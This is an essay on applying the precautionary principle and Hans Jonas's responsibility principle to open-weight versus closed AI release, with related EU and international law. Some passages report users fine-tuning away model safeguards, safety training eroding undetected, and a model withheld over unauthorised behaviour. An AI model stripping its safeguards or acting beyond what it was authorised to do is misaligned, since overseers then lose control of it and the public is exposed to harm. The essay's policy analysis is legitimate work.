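# The precautionary principle and Hans Jonas's responsibility principle applied to AI: open or closed development

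## The two principles and the choice between open and closed AI

A company that has trained a capable artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide who may use it. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through a website or an app, where its staff can watch for misuse. Or it can keep the model private. Nobody can say with confidence how much harm or good a new model would do in strangers' hands, so the company has to decide with incomplete knowledge. Two principles for making such decisions recur in arguments about AI. Under the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. The responsibility principle comes from the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who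 asked people to judge their actions by whether human life can continue afterwards.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how one developer made this choice. The company published the weights of two language models it had built, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before doing so, its staff tested the models on harmful tasks, gave four outside organisations early access to probe Inkling, and retrained the models to see the worst a user could get out of them. They concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other downloadable models already posed. Writers on AI call this added risk the marginal risk of a release.

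Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that Inkling was not among the most capable models, and it thought publishing weights indiscriminately was unsafe. It had in mind systems like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that this model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Defenders could use such a model to repair software before anyone attacks it, but attackers could also use it to break into the many systems that nobody has repaired yet. Thinking Machines Lab did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

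### Three wordings of precaution, and Jonas's imperative

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard example of the weak form. The governments at Rio agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", nobody should put off cost-effective measures just because "full scientific certainty" is missing. Officials may therefore no longer justify waiting on the grounds that nobody has proved the harm. The principle leaves open which measure to take, how plausible the threat must be, and who has to produce the evidence. Critics have focused on these gaps, and Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports their charge that the principle is vacuous on a weak reading and irrational on a strong one.

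The strong form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drops the Rio conditions. Any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough, and there is no clause about cost. The statement moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever wants to carry out the activity. It also makes two procedural demands that people who quote it often leave out: those whom a decision may affect must have a part in making it, and the decision-makers must examine the alternatives, including doing nothing.

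Under the shifted burden of proof, proponents have to show safety up to some threshold before they go ahead, whereas under the older arrangement opponents had to show harm up to some threshold before they could stop anything. Many readers think a company must therefore prove its product safe beyond all doubt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls a misconception. The Wingspread statement does not settle where the threshold lies. The shifted burden also gives a company a reason to investigate its product, while a company whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise may prefer not to look.

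A super-strong form of the precautionary principle sets the highest threshold of proof, forbidding an activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. The United Nations General Assembly came close to this in the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which declared of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) asks for near-certainty of safety and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action, but it confines the rule to suspected severe harm to the public at large. A literal super-strong rule has no such limit and demands unattainable proof, since even a criminal court convicts on less than complete certainty.

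Suppose testers suspect, but cannot demonstrate, that a new model would help amateurs attack hospital computers. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a regulator cannot use the lack of proof as a reason to delay and should take any cost-effective steps, perhaps another round of tests. The strong form requires the developer to provide reasonable evidence of safety before publishing the model. The super-strong form requires the weights to stay private until someone shows that no such attack will follow, which nobody can show for a general-purpose tool.

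In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) told readers to act so that the effects of what they do "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He meant this principle more for public policy than for private conduct, and he paired it with a heuristics of fear, which gives bad forecasts more weight than good ones when humanity itself is at stake. His test covers far fewer cases than the Rio wording does. A factory that poisons a river does serious environmental damage but doesn't threaten the permanence of human life. When that permanence is at stake, Jonas's principle doesn't require measures to be cost-effective.

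### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies it to any danger. They mean situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. For example, if a motor insurer knows that one driver in a thousand has an accident costing £10,000 each year, the expected loss per driver is 0.001 × £10,000, or £10, and the insurer can set a price. Under uncertainty, in the technical sense, people can list the outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones, so they cannot do this calculation. Under ignorance, the list itself is incomplete. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants had not considered that the ozone layer might thin, so they had not assigned that outcome even a low probability.

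Decisions about AI models involve all of these. A developer can measure how often its filters miss a known type of harmful request, which is close to risk. An attack on a hospital by someone using downloaded weights is easy to describe, but nobody can calculate how likely it is. A general-purpose model will also find uses that its makers never thought of, some of them bad. Most real cases don't fit the definitions neatly because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people usually have a vague sense of how likely an outcome is, which is more than the definition of uncertainty allows but less than a calculation needs. The "scientific certainty" of the Rio text therefore does not correspond exactly to any of the technical terms.

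The probabilities matter most when the worst outcome is very bad, but ordinary words for such outcomes are also imprecise. Taleb and colleagues analyse catastrophe as ruin, the total failure of a system. A gambler can keep playing after losing half his money but not after losing all of it, however good the later odds would have been. For the same reason, they treat genetically modified crops as a public risk of global harm and nuclear energy as a more limited and better understood risk. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, an essay on the website of co-author Rupert Read, illustrates the difference with a pedestrian. The worst that can happen to someone crossing a road is being run over. That is terrible for the victim, but because the harm has an upper limit, precaution only gives people a reason not to cross blindfolded and doesn't require them to stay on the pavement.

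Irreversible harm cannot be undone, but it need not be catastrophic. A single death is irreversible, for example, while a deep recession is a disaster for millions of people from which economies recover. The Rio governments' rule covers "serious or irreversible" damage, so either property is enough, while Taleb and colleagues reserve theirs for damage that is both vast and irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the hardest cases to be activities with large benefits and a catastrophic worst outcome whose probability is difficult or impossible to specify. AI may be one of these cases, and Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, classifies it as one.

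### From full open source to unreleased models

In a full open-source release, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. Companies advertise many releases as open that don't include all of this. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, use "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and modify, whatever else the developer withholds, and warn that "open source" often overstates how much outsiders can see. Supporters of open release use a similar definition in an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), which describes models that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" on their own equipment. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM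 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, sit further along the "release spectrum" described in ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights open questions the letter that redrew the AI policy fight*. Customers send requests and receive answers, but the weights never leave the developer's control. Closed access also varies in degree, and Thinking Machines Lab mentions monitored access for programmers, hosted fine-tuning (customers train the model further on the developer's machines without receiving the weights) and access for vetted defenders.

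The most closed models are those that the developer never releases or has not yet released. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks and restricted its use even by employees (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). An unreleased model can still do work inside the company that made it, and possibly cause damage there.

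Where a model sits in this range determines which safeguards can protect it. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Filters and account checks belong to the service around the model. Anthropic, for instance, screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine can leave such filters out. The training that teaches a model to refuse is built into the weights, but a user with little money or expertise can reverse it through fine-tuning, a short course of further training on new examples. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports thousands of versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models,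 from which users have deliberately removed the guardrails. Users can also weaken guardrails by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning eroded a model's safety training and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

A developer that discovers such a problem in a closed model can repair the filter or switch the model off, because every request passes through its own computers. It has no comparable remedy for published weights, because downloaded copies work without any connection to the developer, even if it deletes the original. Anyone who has a copy can also duplicate it and pass it on. Licences do not help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts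 from this loss of control and argues that export rules can still work only if they apply at the right chokepoints.

Some people can use a published model sooner than others. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which determines what is available, from access, which also depends on computing infrastructure and technical skill. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. The need for hardware and skill can slow a model's spread, but it does not allow the developer to recall the model after publication.

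Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whether or not the model turns out to be harmful. The developer gives up option value, the advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known. A company that sells supervised access this year can publish the weights next year, but once it has published them, it cannot withdraw them and return to supervised access. Waiting also has a drawback, because defenders learn by working with capable models. Thinking Machines Lab warns that staged access must move fast enough for what they learn to stay relevant.

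### Findings, weights and the decision to build

"Open" and "closed" can describe research findings as well as weights. A laboratory may publish its methods and test results but not the model, or publish the model and say little about how it was made, as many open-weight developers do when they withhold their training data. In April 2026 Meta, long the company most closely associated with open weights, launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights, a paper on the architecture or any public account of its methods, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. It is therefore consistent to support publishing safety research and sharing knowledge about AI's dangers while opposing the publication of weights.

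The decision whether to build a model at all comes before the choice between open and closed release. OpenAI made the two decisions separately in September 2026. It paused the training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards, and a week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which already existed. The decision to build can also be open or closed, depending on who takes part in it. A firm could publish all its papers and weights and still give outsiders no say in what it trains next. At present, developers mostly make such choices alone. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard even for release, so one company may do little testing and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

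The Wingspread participants wanted that voice, and their list of alternatives included taking no action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested something narrower. He described two ways to slow AI down: limiting the computing power that goes into AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. CyberScoop reports that he prefers the second because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. He also proposed that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

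## Hans Jonas's responsibility principle and its use for AI

Hans Jonas was concerned more with whether people should develop a technology at all than with who may use it. Jonas (1903–1993) studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany when the Nazis took power in 1933 and later taught philosophy at the New School for Social Research in New York. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He wrote it with the exhaustion of the earth and the re-engineering of human beings in mind. He never wrote about releasing AI models, so any conclusion about open or closed release drawn from his work is someone else's inference.

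### How technology outgrew earlier ethics

Moralists before the modern age could assume that nothing people did would damage nature as a whole. Jonas illustrates this in *Technology and Responsibility*, an essay first published in 1973 whose arguments return in the book's first chapter. He quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how humans plough the earth and net the fish of the sea. The chorus describes the earth as untiring, and Jonas reads the sea as equally inexhaustible. Morality dealt with the wrongs people did to one another inside the city, while how they treated the land was a matter of skill.

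Earlier ethics also dealt mainly with effects that were near in time and place. The neighbour in "Love thy neighbour as thyself" is someone alive now. Immanuel Kant thought ordinary people needed no science to know their duty. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended results of a careful and well-meant act.

Jonas thought modern technology ended this arrangement. Its effects spread across the planet and last for generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later generations must act in circumstances their ancestors never faced, where past experience is a poor guide. A century of driving, for example, has helped change the climate, though no single journey had a noticeable effect. Because the damage comes from what everyone does together, Jonas addressed his principle to public policy.

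Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do. They cannot fully meet this duty, because their knowledge of how to build things exceeds their knowledge of how to predict the consequences. He held that not knowing where a technology will finally lead is itself "a reason for responsible restraint". He thought his contemporaries lacked wisdom, and he called restraint the second-best thing to it.

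Jonas argued that Kant's ethics could not ground a duty to future generations. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on rules that they could will everyone to follow, and it tests whether a rule is consistent with itself. Jonas objected that people can imagine humanity ending, or the present generation living well in ways that harm later ones, without contradiction, so a selfish last generation could pass Kant's test. Jonas's own imperative judges actions by their real effects on the future.

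### Responsibility for people who cannot ask for it

Many duties correspond to somebody's right, but people who do not exist yet cannot claim rights, so it is unclear how anyone could owe them anything. Jonas answered with the example of a parent. A newborn baby has done nothing for its parents and cannot demand anything, but they have to look after it. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, the Claremont Review of Books' review of the English edition, quotes his description of this one-way relationship as "the archetype of all responsible action". His other model is the statesman, who chooses the responsibility by seeking office.

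Jonas drew his definition of irresponsibility from parents and statesmen, who both have power over people who depend on them. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a set of excerpts for students in Vienna, reprints the definition. Someone who gains control over another person's welfare, through circumstances or by agreement, also has an obligation for it, and using that power while ignoring the obligation is irresponsible. By this definition, an AI developer has an obligation even to people who have never used its products, provided its decisions affect them. Publishing a model's weights would end the developer's control over the model, but the developer would still be responsible for the decision to publish because it had full control at the time.

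Jonas also tried to prove that humanity ought to go on existing. Every organism works to stay alive, so there are purposes in nature, and he held that having purposes is plainly better than having none. Humans are the only creatures able to take responsibility for the others, so their first duty is to ensure that beings with this ability continue to exist.

Few commentators think the proof works. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds it close to circular, since Jonas puts values into his description of nature from the start. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation from the University of Georgia, calls the argument "ultimately untenable" but tries to repair parts of it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas acknowledges the weak point, admitting that his starting point "exploits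 a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Most readers will share the preference, and they can agree that humanity should survive even if they don't accept his philosophy of biology. Without the proof, however, they will find it harder to defend his further claim that no benefit could justify putting that survival at risk.

### The heuristics of fear

People readily fear dangers to themselves. Jonas thought this fear could mostly prevent nuclear war, because anyone can picture dying in one. But hardly anyone fears slow disasters that will strike strangers in two hundred years. In 1973 he doubted that fear could help with distant dangers at all, and wondered whether ethics would need to bring back a sense of the sacred.

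By 1979 Jonas had a different answer: people should cultivate the fear on purpose. According to Dinneen, he held that people have a duty to imagine the long-term effects of their actions, using the best forecasts they can get, and then a duty to let these imagined effects move them. Jonas worried that without the second step, forecasts would only feed idle curiosity or equally idle pessimism.

A heuristic is a method of discovery, and Jonas expected fear to reveal what people value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote. His example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a comfortable society that breeds and drugs its members into contentment. Humanity faces no threat of extinction in the novel, yet most readers recoil, and so learn that they want more for their descendants than survival and comfort. This explains why the imperative protects "genuine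 human life" and not just human life.

The 1973 essay gives similar but less remote cases, such as giving schoolchildren drugs to make them want to learn, or calming aggressive people with electrodes in the brain. Jonas thought that every such shortcut took away some of a person's dignity, even if the person consented and suffered no side effects. A future in which AI systems kept everyone safe and made all the important decisions might fail his test for the same reason.

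Jonas argued that the bad forecast should take priority because the stakes are enormous and nobody can predict well enough to rule out the worst. He knew this was one-sided, and defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. He believed modern societies were prone to trust technology too much. His defence is weaker in a society that already fears the technology.

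Jonas also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster they warned of doesn't happen, since they raised the alarm to prevent it. "To have been wrong may be their merit," he wrote. This defence is fair to a forecaster whose warning changed what people did. But it also makes warnings hard to check afterwards, because a disaster that never came may have been averted or may never have been likely. Telling which requires finding out what people did differently because of the warning, and whether that could have prevented the disaster.

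### The rule against staking humanity, and the exception

Nearly every action puts other people's interests at some risk, because nobody can foresee all its effects. But Jonas held that no one may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole "a stake in the hazards of action".

The rule conflicts with the ordinary way of weighing risks. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of doubling human welfare and a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. If welfare today counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the expected value of going ahead is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0, or 1.98, almost twice the value of doing nothing. Someone who goes by expected value would accept the gamble, but Jonas would refuse it even if the benefit were ten times larger.

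Jonas allowed an exception, in a passage that Gabriel reprints from the German edition. A person may sometimes stake everything that others have if it is in their interest and the aim is to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. Similarly, a surgeon may attempt a dangerous operation on a dying patient, but may not risk a healthy patient's life to make her a champion runner. Jonas added that the exception does not cover the great ventures of technology, which people undertake to improve on what they already have and, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on earth.

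It is not obvious how the exception fits with the rule. The exception concerns "other people's interests", whereas the rule about humanity contains the word "never". On a strict reading, a leader may stake the fate of a nation to save it, but nobody may stake the species for any reason. A looser reading lets the exception apply when humanity is already in danger and every course carries some risk of losing it. Using the exception in an argument about AI requires the looser reading.

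A laboratory might use Jonas's principle to argue that it must build a powerful system first because a worse actor otherwise will. The greatest evil here would be an uncontrollable system from a careless rival, or a controllable one in the hands of a tyrant. The argument has the right form, since the laboratory would be risking everyone's future to avert that evil, but whether it succeeds depends on the facts. The rival must be so close that the danger would remain if the laboratory stopped. The laboratory's system must also make the rival's less dangerous, which finishing first does not do by itself. Finally, the evil must be on Jonas's scale, so losing a market or a country's technical lead is not enough.

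The race may also create the danger that the laboratory cites. Theis (2019) lists competition among the causes that Jonas gave for technology's constant advance, and quotes his remark that every innovation spreads quickly through the "technological ecumene", the worldwide community of technology users. A laboratory that builds a system first may therefore show its rivals how to build one too. If two laboratories each regard the other as the worse actor, both can invoke the exception and end up in the race they say they want to avoid.

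The promise of cures or abundance does not qualify, because these are greater goods. Jonas does contrast technology's ventures with attempts to relieve "the unbearable", and an advocate could argue that many diseases are unbearable. But humanity has always lived with disease, and Jonas was wary even of abolishing death. He argued in 1973 that a world without death would have to do without births, and so without newcomers who see everything for the first time.

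Supporters of open release can also use the exception. Jonas wants to protect the essence of humanity as well as its existence, so they can argue that permanent control of AI by a few companies or governments would be the greatest evil, and that publication is a risk worth taking to prevent it. Supporters of withholding need the exception less, because a developer that withholds a model can still release it later, and so risks little unless the delay itself endangers humanity.

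### Jonas in the debate about AI

The most direct application of Jonas to AI is an argument for halting its development. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, discusses a March 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called for an indefinite worldwide halt because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. Henriques, a Brazilian philosopher, says he is not competent to defend Yudkowsky's position on technical grounds and argues from Jonas instead. He distinguishes *medo*, a fear that paralyses, from *temor*, a fear that leads people to take responsibility for their actions, and says Jonas asks for the second. He grants that extinction through AI is only a possibility, but argues that on Jonas's terms a possibility is reason enough to pause.

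He supports this by comparing the two possible mistakes. If the critics of AI are right and development continues, everyone dies and future generations are never born. If the optimists are right and development stops, the world loses only some technical progress and commercial competition.

The comparison works only if extinction is a serious possibility. Henriques cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 per cent chance that humans would fail to stop AI from causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The figure is only an opinion, but it shows that some experts share the fear. His comparison is weaker on the harms of a halt. A halt could delay life-saving medicines, and if only careful developers obeyed it, it could leave AI development to careless ones. A follower of Jonas can accept the delay to medicines, because greater goods do not justify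 risking humanity. Careless developers are a harder problem because they could cause the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent.

Enforcing the ban raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky's proposals include air strikes on data centres that break it. Strikes on another country could start a war, and a war between nuclear powers could also put humanity at stake. Anyone using Jonas's book to justify the strikes would have to invoke the exception, just as the laboratory does.

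Other philosophers have used Jonas to decide who is responsible for what an AI system does. *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l'IA*, by Ngono and Tambanga, starts from an interview in which Jonas was asked whether people who let computers or neural networks reach a decision hand over part of their responsibility. He said no, replying that subjects make decisions and bear responsibility for them, and that a machine can never take that responsibility from them.

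Ngono and Tambanga explain this answer through the rest of Jonas's philosophy. Courts usually assign responsibility after a fault, whereas Jonas's kind of responsibility concerns the future and limits what the powerful may do. Something with power is responsible only if it also has a will, freedom and feeling, which they say AI systems lack. They conclude that more capable machines increase the responsibility of the companies and engineers who make them. On this view, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that the model acted on its own. Their argument is less useful for an open-weight model that one firm trains, a stranger alters and a third person misuses, because all three are human subjects and they do not say how to divide the responsibility among them.

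In the same interview, Jonas dismissed as "pure speculation" the idea that an automaton might come alive, acquire a soul and cause people trouble by its own will. Henriques therefore applies the heuristics of fear to a danger close to one that Jonas did not take seriously. Jonas's dismissal does not refute Henriques because, as Henriques stresses, Yudkowsky's scenario requires only a machine that performs as if it were more intelligent than people. Such a machine need not be conscious or have a soul. Jonas was also speaking of the computers of his own time.

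### Which disasters count

Guillaume reads Jonas as holding that the possibility of the worst case is enough to rule out a choice, and that its probability is not decisive. Taken literally, this would let anyone veto anything by imagining a bad enough outcome. One person can imagine a chess program that develops into a threat to humanity, and another can imagine an asteroid that only a future AI could deflect. The principle would then require us both to ban the program and to build it.

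Jonas's rule against total stakes does not apply to ordinary harms, such as fraud committed with a model's help. Jonas also preferred preservation to progress, as a passage in Gabriel makes clear. This preference favours leaving things as they are when the case for change is speculative, but it is of limited use in AI, where one developer's restraint may preserve little.

Dinneen quotes Jonas as saying that knowledge of mere possibilities is too weak for prediction but enough for finding moral principles. Readers can learn what they value from *Brave New World* whether or not anyone could build such a society. Deciding whether to stop a real project takes more than imagining disasters, because one has to know which of them the project might actually cause. For that, Jonas looked to the sciences. He called for a "comparative futurology" and wrote that a philosopher can only listen to ecologists,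 agronomists, chemists and other specialists about the limits of nature. He conceded that their numerical forecasts were still uncertain.

So a threat is credible, roughly, when the relevant science supports it, which excludes the chess program. But Jonas's appeal to science does not settle disputes among experts, such as those about advanced AI, or set a minimum probability that a forecast of doom must reach. One way to fill the gap is to ask for a causal account whose steps other people can check. Someone who fears that a published model will lead to an engineered pandemic would have to show that the model supplies knowledge the attacker could not get elsewhere, that the attacker could carry out the laboratory work, and that the pathogen would spread. Someone who fears the consequences of withholding the model should have to give the same kind of account. This requirement is an addition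 to Jonas, and it brings back some of the weighing of evidence that his rule was meant to limit.

### Restraint by persuasion or by force

Jonas doubted that elected governments could protect the future, because they answer to people alive now. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote in 1973. In the book's political chapters he also asked what kind of state could impose sacrifices on its citizens for later generations.

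Dinneen collects the passages by Jonas that have troubled readers. Assuming that a universal catastrophe is approaching, Jonas wonders whether a modified Marxist state might cope better than a liberal, capitalist one. He considers a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and also Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. He says that the cuts in consumption he thought necessary should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". The political theorist Kerry Whiteside regards this as eco-authoritarianism, rule by force on behalf of the environment. Whiteside thinks it follows from two of Jonas's assumptions, that the public will not limit itself and that most people find the science hard to understand. Whiteside also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an ideal communism.

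Dinneen replies that Jonas does discuss actual communist states, and a review in the Claremont Review of Books supports him. It reports that Jonas credited Marxism in theory with central planning, total power and an ascetic morality, but found that the regimes in practice pursued economic gain and worshipped technology much as their rivals did. Dinneen then suggests that Jonas is using the heuristics of fear when he describes the tyranny, so that readers will restrain themselves while they still have the choice. This fits Jonas's hope, in the same pages, that "the grim truth" might inspire the many as well as the few. But a person can dread a tyranny and still think it justified as a last resort, and the words "compelled if necessary" are easier to read that way.

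These passages bear on closed AI, although Jonas did not draw the connection. A company that keeps a powerful model private for everyone's protection asks the public to trust a small, well-informed group whose reasoning outsiders cannot fully check. Jonas's own findings about Marxist states are a reason for caution, since their rulers had the power to impose restraint but used it to pursue growth. Unlike the Wingspread statement, his imperative also gives the people affected no part in the decision. Guillaume considers this a political weakness and says that philosophers still have to work out how a democracy could put the responsibility principle into practice. Someone can accept what Jonas says about the future and still insist that the people affected take part in the decision.

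### Whether Jonas is a source of the precautionary principle

Dinneen writes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who edited a 2008 collection on his work, credits him with formulating it. The two principles are obviously similar, since both concern public policy and, under both, uncertainty is no excuse for carrying on. The German legal term for the precautionary principle, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, even suggests something like a parent's care, since *Vorsorge* means providing in advance. But Jonas never used that term and wrote instead of *Vorsicht*, which means ordinary caution.

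Guillaume considers the two principles "far from close". Jonas lays down an absolute moral obligation towards the future, while the precautionary principle is a legal and political rule for managing certain risks. Those who apply the legal rule take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. The legal rule also takes economic cost into account and requires more than a bare possibility of harm. Guillaume thinks these features make it too weak for the dangers it is supposed to address, though he admits that Jonas's alternative depends on a doubtful metaphysics and is hard to reconcile with democratic procedure.

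This argument is about the content of the two principles. The people who drafted environmental law may have read Jonas and softened the spirit of his book for legal use. But no one can settle what one principle requires of an AI developer by quoting the other.

The two principles would often lead to different decisions. Under the precautionary principle, a regulator could let a company offer a powerful model through a monitored service and tighten the conditions if necessary. A strict follower of Jonas would forbid even that if the model put humanity at stake. The difference shrinks when the company wants to publish the weights, because publication is irreversible and provisional measures are of little use afterwards. Regulators cannot use the responsibility principle to decide on models whose worst likely effects are fraud or attacks on hospital computers, so they have to rely on the precautionary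 principle and ordinary law.

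## The precautionary principle in law, from the environment to AI

West German governments developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s as a legal response to pollution, including acid rain and a dirty North Sea. Thousands of factories, farms and cars contributed to the damage, so nobody could prove that one chimney or pipe had killed a particular forest or fishery. A government that waited for such proof would have acted too late or never. AI is a very different problem from acid rain, and lawyers disagree about how far courts and treaties have already extended the principle.

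### From the North Sea to the EU treaties

Ministers from the countries around the North Sea took the idea into international politics. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reprints their declarations. In London in 1987, they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act on substances that are poisonous, break down slowly and build up in living things, even where no evidence proved a link between emissions and effects. Chemists could measure those properties in a laboratory but could not show how much damage the substances were doing in the open sea.

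The Rio Declaration of 1992 extended the rule to serious or irreversible environmental damage of any kind, and governments put similar wording into that year's conventions on climate change and biological diversity. European governments also wrote the principle into the Maastricht Treaty, and it is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article covers only environmental policy and does not define the principle, but it requires EU lawmakers to consider the available scientific data and the costs and benefits of acting or not acting.

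European judges then applied the principle to health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had banned exports of British beef because scientists suspected that people could catch a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998. It held that where a risk to health is uncertain, the EU's institutions "may take protective measures" without waiting until its full seriousness is clear. In a later case about medicines, *Artegodan*, EU judges called precaution a general principle of EU law. This extension from the environment to health is a useful precedent for extending the principle to AI. But the judges in the beef case were asked only whether the EU was allowed to act, not whether it had to.

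### The Commission's tests

The European Commission published its communication on the precautionary principle during a trade dispute with the United States, which wanted to sell hormone-treated beef that the EU had banned. Other governments suspected that Europeans were using precaution to keep out foreign goods, so the Commission explained when the EU would invoke the principle and what limits it would accept.

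Officials first have to identify a possible harmful effect and evaluate the science as completely as they can. They should consider minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible. The principle applies only if the data are still too incomplete or contradictory to determine how large the risk is. Politicians then decide how much risk society will accept. They may impose a ban, but they may also fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

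Any measure regulators choose has to be proportionate to the level of protection they want. It should not aim at zero risk, and they should look for a less restrictive measure that would protect people equally well. The European Commission added that a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response. A regulator worried about a new AI model would therefore have to ask whether monitored access would be safe enough before banning its release.

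Measures must also be consistent with those already in force for similar risks, and must treat comparable cases alike. A regulator would need an objective reason to restrict an open-weight model but not an equally capable closed one. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that is probably a good enough reason.

Officials must compare the advantages and disadvantages of acting with those of not acting. The comparison includes non-economic factors, such as whether the public will accept a measure. The Commission, following the EU courts, gives public health more weight than economic considerations. Finally, measures must be open to review. They are provisional in that they last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high, rather than until a set date. Somebody must also be responsible for the research that could justify ending them.

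The Commission declined to put the burden of proof on companies in every case. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them, because lawmakers treat these products as hazardous from the start. For other products, the EU decides case by case. The EU's version therefore falls between the weak form agreed at Rio and the strong form of the Wingspread statement. Politicians also decide how much protection they want, so two governments could apply every test properly to the same AI model and reach opposite decisions.

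### Whether international law obliges states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They say that precaution is a general principle of international law, that the threat from AI is serious enough to trigger it, and that the principle requires states to act. They then use the human right to life to ground this duty more firmly in treaties and to identify tribunals that could enforce it.

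They base their claim that the principle reaches beyond the environment mainly on treaties about chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and on the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, which allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. They add that environmental law has always been concerned with human welfare. The Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

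Druzin and colleagues cite substantial contrary authorities in their footnotes. The WTO's Appellate Body observed in 1998 that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, although the European Commission had declared it a full principle of international law in 2000. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. States have also so far extended it only through treaties on particular kinds of product. When European governments negotiated a convention on AI in 2024, they agreed only that each country should "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, and did not mention extinction.

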